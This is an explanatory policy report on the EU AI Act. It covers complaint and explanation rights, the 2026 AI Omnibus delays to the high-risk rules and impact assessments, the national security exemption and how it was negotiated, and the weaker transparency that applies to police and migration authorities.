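The groups had asked for a separate section of the Act on the rights of affected people, but they got a short chapter on remedies. It lets people complain to the market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act. It also lets someone seriously affected by a decision based on an Annex III system ask the deployer for an explanation. For example, a claimant who loses housing benefit could ask the city what part a fraud score played in the decision.

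In their 2024 assessment, the groups criticised the lack of a right to representation and said that public interest organisations could not lodge complaints. The second point seems too pessimistic, because Article 85 lets "any natural or legal person" complain, and an association is a legal person. A more serious weakness is that the authority must take a complaint into account but need not give the complainant a decision.

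Consumer organisations have another legal route because the AI Act amended the EU directive on representative actions, which lets approved organisations sue a business on behalf of many consumers. The amendment has applied since 27 July 2026. It suits the members of BEUC, the consumer federation, because few people would go to court alone over an opaque credit score. It does not help the benefit claimant, whose dispute is with a public authority, not a business.

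The right to complain has applied since August 2026. But until the high-risk rules take effect, people can complain only about breaches of other parts of the Act, such as the bans. The right to an explanation probably has little use before then, because it applies only to systems that count as high-risk.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

Parliament and the Council reached a deal on the Omnibus on 7 May 2026. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. It delays the rules for Annex III systems by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, although the groups say 15 months. It delays the rules for Annex I products by a year.

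Article 27 is among the postponed rules, so no deployer has to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) under it yet. Only Article 5 already requires FRIAs, which police must complete before using live remote biometric identification. The AI Office had still not issued its FRIA template in June 2026, when EDRi and its partners wrote that the template would be important for keeping FRIAs meaningful. The Omnibus repeats the instruction to produce the template but sets no deadline.

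Many systems will escape the rules for longer. A system that reaches the market before December 2027 must comply only if its design later changes significantly, so ECNL expects providers to rush products out. Under the recitals, which explain the regulation, a provider that has sold a single unit before the deadline can go on selling the same model without new obligations. A bank that buys an old model of credit-scoring software in 2029 may therefore never need a FRIA for it. The exemption ends in August 2030 for public authorities.

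The Omnibus kept the FRIA, which some companies had wanted to abolish. Under the original Article 27, a FRIA was to "complement" an existing DPIA. Deployers may now refer to the relevant parts of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. In its own guide, ECNL had recommended cross-references. In their joint analysis, EDRi and its partners are more worried that deployers will claim that the DPIA covers everything and skip the rest. Mantelero found that DPIAs in practice give minimal attention to rights other than data protection. The city's DPIA would probably cover who can see the claimants' data, but it might not cover what happens to a family whose rent money stops.

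A change to the rules on staff knowledge of AI could also make fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs) less useful. Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff knew enough about AI. Now they must only help staff develop that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. The groups fear that officials will be less able to challenge a system's output. Lawmakers replied that strict obligations did not suit every company and burdened small ones in particular.

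The Omnibus also makes equality bodies and other public bodies that protect fundamental rights request information about AI systems through the market surveillance authority, which must now provide access without undue delay. These bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws, but an equality body investigating the city's fraud program may have to wait for the market surveillance authority to act.

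One change the groups opposed could help the city find discrimination. Deployers of high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It is hard for an office to tell whether its program treats an ethnic minority unfairly if it does not know who belongs to that minority. The groups warn that the permission will make sensitive data a normal part of AI development. The law sets conditions, including deletion once the bias has been corrected, and how well deployers follow them will matter more than the permission itself.

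The groups also objected to two concessions to industry. After pressure from industry and the German government, lawmakers moved AI in machinery out of the main high-risk rules and into machinery law. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to that law by August 2028, but they will be health and safety rules, which may not cover problems such as the monitoring of workers. Lawmakers also extended simplified documentation to companies with up to about 750 employees. The groups replied that a company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its software is.

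### The dispute over the Omnibus

EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) calls for rejecting the law, arguing that reopening rules before they apply gives companies a second chance to weaken whatever they dislike. It also criticises the Commission for proposing major changes without a proper impact assessment. Agustín Reyna, the head of BEUC, called the original proposal "deregulation almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech" (Euronews, 2025).

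The arguments for the delay are missing standards, unprepared authorities and cost. The technical standards that are supposed to show providers how to meet the high-risk requirements were late. Many governments had also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that enforce the Act. Hanane Taidi, who heads an association of testing and certification companies, said in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) that without these authorities, no body could be approved to assess AI systems. According to the Omnibus, applying the rules on time would have significantly increased costs, but its recitals give no figure.

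The groups answered that the Commission should have provided guidance and money instead of changing the law. Guidance and money might have prevented the problem, but by mid-2026 they could not have produced the missing standards in time. The argument for delay is convincing for providers, who would otherwise have had to prove compliance without those standards.

The argument for delay is weaker for fundamental rights impact assessments (FRIAs). A city can work out whom its fraud program might harm without a technical standard, but it needs information from the provider about how the program works and where it fails. The provider's duty to supply that information was also postponed. Lawmakers could still have kept the original date for FRIAs and let deployers start with the information available and update their assessments later.

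The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the law from the other direction in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), considering the AI Act too demanding and the Omnibus mostly cosmetic. For instance, the planned standards are meant to work across fields as different as healthcare and policing, and a later deadline doesn't make that easier. She also argues that complicated rules favour companies with enough lawyers to handle them, and that this does little for fundamental rights.

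Raposo and the digital rights groups want opposite things from the law, but they agree that the delay does not by itself give companies legal certainty. If the standards are still missing in late 2027, companies will be able to use the same argument to ask for another postponement.

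## How do the groups judge the exemptions for national security, police and migration authorities?

A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) or a public register matters most when the deployer can arrest, deport or spy on people. Governments negotiated exceptions for these deployers. The AI Act excludes national security entirely. It applies to police and migration authorities but lets them keep more information secret than other public bodies.

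### What Article 2(3) leaves out

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems from the Act insofar as they are sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption extends to the Act's bans, so an intelligence service that uses live facial recognition purely for national security does not have to meet the conditions in Article 5.

The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it also covers private suppliers. The legal researcher Plixavra Vogiatzoglou notes in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that security agencies may lack the money and skills to build AI systems without industry. If the exclusion covered only the state, a company selling software to an intelligence service would still have a provider's duties.

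The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If the company also sells the system to the police, it has to make the system comply with the Act, though the intelligence service can still use it for national security without following the rules for deployers. If someone uses a national security system for policing, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. A supplier that sells to both police and intelligence services therefore needs either one compliant product or two versions, and Vogiatzoglou doubts that a version made only to avoid the Act would be profitable.

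French intelligence, German state police forces and the EU agencies Europol and Frontex all use Gotham, a platform made by the American data analysis company Palantir, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Enforcement spotlight* (2026). The think tank writes that the Act does not apply when these agencies invoke national security. This oversimplifies the German case, because a platform that detectives use for ordinary crimes is not exclusively a national security system.

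### How the wording changed

The Commission's 2021 draft excluded only systems for exclusively military purposes. When Slovenia, then chairing the Council, proposed a compromise text, ECNL (2022) found it unclear whether the military exclusion covered peacekeeping or systems that companies developed on their own initiative to sell to armies.

France wanted to exclude national security from the Act as well. On 18 November 2022, its representative told the other ambassadors that "the exclusion of security and defence … must be maintained at all costs," according to minutes obtained by Investigate Europe (2025), a team of journalists. The Council agreed its position that day, exempting military, defence and national security systems (Agence Europe, *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*). Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech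 Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria later spoke in support of France.

A Council proposal leaked from the trilogue in December 2023 had a narrower national security exemption than the final law. The journalist Maximilian Henning published the proposal in full in *The Member States' Wish List*. It excluded only military and defence systems outright. A separate sentence preserved the member states' powers over national security but did not define their limits, so the courts could have decided those case by case. The final Article 2(3) keeps this sentence and also adds national security to the outright exclusion.

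It is unclear who made this change. According to ECNL's *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the Council presidency pressed Parliament, after a sleepless night, to accept compromises on national security that had not come up in the preparatory meetings. A source in Parliament told Investigate Europe, "This battle was one of the toughest and we lost it."

### What Parliament gave up and what it got

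The last trilogue began on 6 December 2023 and took more than 36 hours, the first 22 without a break. Spain held the presidency and wanted a deal before the European elections and before Hungary took over in mid-2024. One official recalled that the negotiators reached the bans at six in the morning.

Parliament was divided over the Council's demands. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, supported them at least for a while, according to Henning. So did Iratxe García Pérez, who led the Social Democrats in Parliament and whose party governed Spain. The other lead negotiator, Brando Benifei, opposed them, and Parliament's side eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands with more bans.

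| Subject | Council's leaked text | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Leaves national powers intact, but no outright exclusion | Outright exclusion |
| Emotion recognition | Ban only at work and in education | The same |
| Sorting people by race, religion or politics | Allowed if the trait has a direct link to a specific crime or threat | Banned, with an unclear exception for police |
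| Predictive policing | Ban only on investigating someone solely because of a prediction | Ban on predicting a person's crimes solely from profiling or personality traits |
| Identifying people from recordings | Police notify the authorities | Police usually need authorisation |
| Crimes that justify a live search for a suspect | 19 | 16 |

Parliament gave up its full ban on live facial recognition and its ban on emotion recognition by police and border authorities. In return it got tighter rules on recordings, predictive policing and categorisation. It also cut the time police have to request authorisation after an emergency search from 48 hours to 24. The leaked text would have required a court to authorise each live search, but the final Act also allows an independent administrative authority to do so. The Council also got crime analytics (software that looks for hidden patterns in large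 datasets) removed from the high-risk list.

### The governments' reasons

The governments argued that Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Lawmakers repeated this in Recital 24 of the Act and added that national security work has its own operational needs and national rules.

The governments' other arguments were about policing. Investigate Europe quotes a French document of 24 November 2023 arguing for keeping the ability to search for someone "expressing a religious belief or political opinion", for instance by wearing a badge, if that person is involved in violent extremism or poses a terrorist risk. The badge is a poor example, because it is not biometric data, so a ban on biometric categorisation would probably not stop police from looking for it. Spain, which already used predictive policing, called it an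 important tool for effective police work, and Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland also argued against banning it completely. Denmark wanted any ban on emotion recognition to be proportionate and to apply only where there was a risk of discrimination.

France's delegation also made a commercial argument, warning on 15 November 2023 that strict rules could drive companies to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role".

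### Do the EU treaties forbid the exemption?

In the joint assessment published by Amnesty International in April 2024, the groups argued that the EU treaties do not justify a blanket exemption for national security and that such an exemption contradicts the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. They accepted that national security can justify exceptions, but wanted them assessed case by case.

The main precedents are two judgments of 6 October 2020. *Privacy International* concerned a British law that made telecoms companies pass everyone's traffic and location data to the intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French rules that made companies store such data. Several governments argued that EU privacy law could not apply, because national security was their responsibility alone.

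The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed. According to its *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), a national law that requires telecoms companies to store data or hand it over falls under the EU's directive on electronic privacy, even when its purpose is national security. The Court ruled out the blanket transfer of data to intelligence agencies and blanket storage as a preventive measure. It was ruling on what governments may require of companies, although Investigate Europe describes the case law as finding that French telecoms companies had broken EU law.

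The judgments also allow a country facing a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" to order companies to store everyone's data for a limited time, if a court or an independent body can review the order. The country may then also have software analyse the data of all users. Vogiatzoglou explains that the national security exception still applies when a state acts without involving private companies.

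Article 4(2) does not put everything done for national security beyond the reach of EU law, so it did not require lawmakers to write such a broad exemption. This defeats the strongest version of the governments' argument. Danes je nov dan, a Slovenian organisation affiliated with EDRi, makes the same point in EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025).

It is harder to show that the treaties forbid the exemption. In 2020 the Court was interpreting a directive that already regulated telecoms companies, whereas in the AI Act lawmakers chose not to regulate certain systems, which the EU is generally free to do. Vogiatzoglou writes that the exemption "arguably" conflicts with the case law. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*, by ECNL staff members Prabu and Wisniak (2026), treats it as an open question whether rulings about electronic communications extend to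 AI.

The groups have a better argument about what counts as national security. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court defined it as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, including from activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism. The Court distinguished these threats from the general risk of tensions and disturbances, even serious ones. A court could apply this definition to Article 2(3). According to eucrim, the Commission also calls for a narrow reading of the Act's exclusions in its guidelines on the bans.

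The groups exaggerated when they called national security "a largely digital rights-free zone", because other laws still apply where the AI Act does not. If a company or the police collected personal data, EU data protection law and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights can apply even when an intelligence service uses it. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exclusion for national security, and national constitutions also bind intelligence services.

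Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Investigate Europe that he expected the exemptions to have little practical effect because of these other laws. Rosamunde van Brakel, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was less reassured because oversight usually begins after a violation. The AI Act's safeguards would have added checks before anyone used a system.

### The same cameras at a demonstration

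Suppose the police use live facial recognition at a climate demonstration to find a murder suspect, in a country whose law allows this. An hour later, the intelligence service connects to the same cameras to look for people it believes are planning sabotage for a foreign state.

| Safeguard | Police search | Intelligence search |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation by a court or independent authority | Required by the AI Act | Only if national law requires it |
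| FRIA | Required | Not required by the AI Act |
| Registration | In a non-public part of the EU database | None |
| Notice to supervisory authorities | After each use | None under the AI Act |
| Two people confirm each match | From December 2027, unless the law considers this disproportionate | Not required by the AI Act |
| Provider's duties | Once the high-risk rules apply to the system | The same, because the police use the system too |
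| Data protection law | EU rules for police | EU rules for data collected by the police, otherwise national law |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Applies | Applies |

The demonstrators would not notice any difference. If the intelligence service then used the system to help the police prosecute people for blocking a road, the Act would apply again because that would be law enforcement.

Investigate Europe writes that police with national security concerns could now freely target demonstrations with AI surveillance. Under the Court's definition, an ordinary climate protest is not a threat to national security, so this would usually be an abuse of the exemption. But the groups complained in 2024 that there were no clear national procedures for checking whether a threat is real and serious enough. An intelligence service also does not have to tell the authorities that enforce the Act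 about its search, so they may never learn of it.

Danes je nov dan has proposed that Slovenia use its own law to define national security uses narrowly and to set up a public register that includes the AI systems used for them. A narrow definition would reveal nothing about governments' operations, though they may be reluctant to publish the register.

### Secrecy for police and migration authorities

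Police and migration authorities can avoid public scrutiny without invoking national security. They register their high-risk systems in a closed part of the EU database, which only the Commission and certain supervisory authorities can access, and they and their providers enter less information than others do. The public cannot see from the register that an authority uses a particular system, or read the summary of its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

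According to Amnesty International's joint assessment, providers that supply police or migration authorities do not have to explain in the database why they declared a system not high-risk. They must still register the system, but in the closed part of the database.

Several smaller exceptions protect what the Act calls sensitive operational data. For example, police do not have to include it when they report problems with a system to the provider. The leaked text, which Henning's *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten* reproduces at greater length, also restricts what authorities may disclose if publication would endanger public or national security. Security is a good reason to hide the details of an investigation, since a suspect could use them to escape, but a weaker reason to hide a government's use of AI to assess visa applications.

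The groups said authorities often misuse public security as a ground for exceptions, but the public security exception from reporting a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) applies only when the market surveillance authority allows a system to be used before the usual checks are complete. That authority should therefore already know about the system.

The Act does require outside supervision of high-risk systems used by police and migration authorities, either by data protection authorities or by bodies that meet similar requirements.

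### Do migrants get weaker protection?

The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition's *A dangerous precedent* (2024) argues that lawmakers created a separate and weaker set of rules for migration in the AI Act. The coalition formed in February 2023 to press for better protection of migrants. More than 160 organisations also called for this before Parliament voted on its position, in a joint statement published as Statewatch's *The EU Artifical Intelligence Act must protect people on the move*.

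The coalition's central complaint was that lawmakers banned none of the practices it considered most dangerous for migrants, and it is right about that. Lawmakers refused to ban discriminatory risk assessments of migrants, or forecasting tools when authorities use them to help push people back at a border. They also left border authorities free to use emotion recognition, including AI lie detectors. But the coalition's claim that the prohibitions "do not extend to the migration context" is too sweeping, because the bans on scraping faces and on sorting people by race or religion have no exception for migration authorities.

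Greece had asked for border zones and prisons to be explicitly excluded from the ban on live facial recognition. The final ban covers only publicly accessible spaces, which, according to the recitals, do not include border control areas or prisons.

The coalition also objected that the high-risk list leaves out biometric identification, fingerprint scanners and forecasting tools. It is right about tools that forecast migration, because the list covers assessments of individual people. Its complaint about identification is doubtful, because the list includes AI that migration authorities use to detect, recognise or identify people, and excludes only the verification of travel documents. A scanner that uses AI to identify people therefore seems to be covered.

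Migrants will also wait longer for protection, because AI in the EU's large migration and security databases does not have to comply until the end of 2030 if it was in use before the deadline for new systems. These databases include Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints; the Schengen Information System, which border guards check for alerts; and ETIAS, which screens visa-free travellers before they come to Europe. Amnesty International's contributors feared that surveillance would have become normal by then. The bans already apply to these systems, but they do not cover the risk assessments that worry the coalition most.

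Parliament shares responsibility with governments for these gaps. Access Now's *Human rights protections…with exceptions*, published after the December 2023 deal, points out that even Parliament was reluctant to ban the most dangerous AI systems used in migration.

### The groups' verdicts

Carme Artigas, who presented the deal for the Spanish government, said it contained "no loopholes" undermining fundamental rights. None of the groups agreed, but their first reactions differed in tone. From the beginning, Access Now described the Act as a concession to industry and law enforcement. It said the exceptions made the ban on live facial recognition "a guidebook on how to use" the technology. After the final vote in Parliament, it titled its statement "a failure for human rights, a victory for industry and law enforcement".

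AlgorithmWatch's *AI Act deal* began with what the groups had won. It credited three years of civil society campaigning for the FRIA and the transparency duties for deployers, but said major loopholes weakened these "big wins". AlgorithmWatch compared the deal with the Commission's draft, while Access Now mostly compared it with the groups' demands.

ECNL also credited its own and its partners' advocacy for the FRIA, but feared that the national security exemption would undermine every safeguard in the Act. It blamed the closed trilogue talks, which gave the public no chance to object to late compromises. According to Computer Weekly, a later ECNL study found that lawmakers had negotiated the Act "in a rush" and listed the exemption among five fundamental flaws.

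In the joint assessment of April 2024, contributors from EDRi, Amnesty International and these three groups called the partial bans an important signal, but argued that the exceptions could make some forms of surveillance look legitimate.

### Have governments used the exemption?

There is no well-documented case of a government invoking Article 2(3) since the bans took effect in February 2025. Prabu and Wisniak wrote in February 2026 that Hungary had not invoked it for its use of facial recognition against protesters. ECNL, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the rights network Liberties had asked the Commission to start infringement proceedings against Hungary. Those proceedings would test the ban on live facial recognition, but they would test the exemption only if Hungary relied on it in its defence. Prabu and Wisniak report no court challenge to the exemption.

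The lack of known cases is weak evidence that governments do not use the exemption, because the Act does not require intelligence services to announce when they rely on it. Lawmakers are unlikely to narrow the exemption soon. The Centre for Future Generations thinks it improbable that the Act will be extended to national security while the EU is trying to simplify its rules.

A Spanish case that did not involve the AI Act shows how a government may stretch the term "national security" to cover an ordinary welfare program. Spain uses software called BOSCO to decide who gets help with electricity bills. In 2018 the organisation Civio asked for the software's source code, and the government refused, citing national security among its reasons. In 2025 Spain's Supreme Court rejected the argument and ordered the government to give Civio access.
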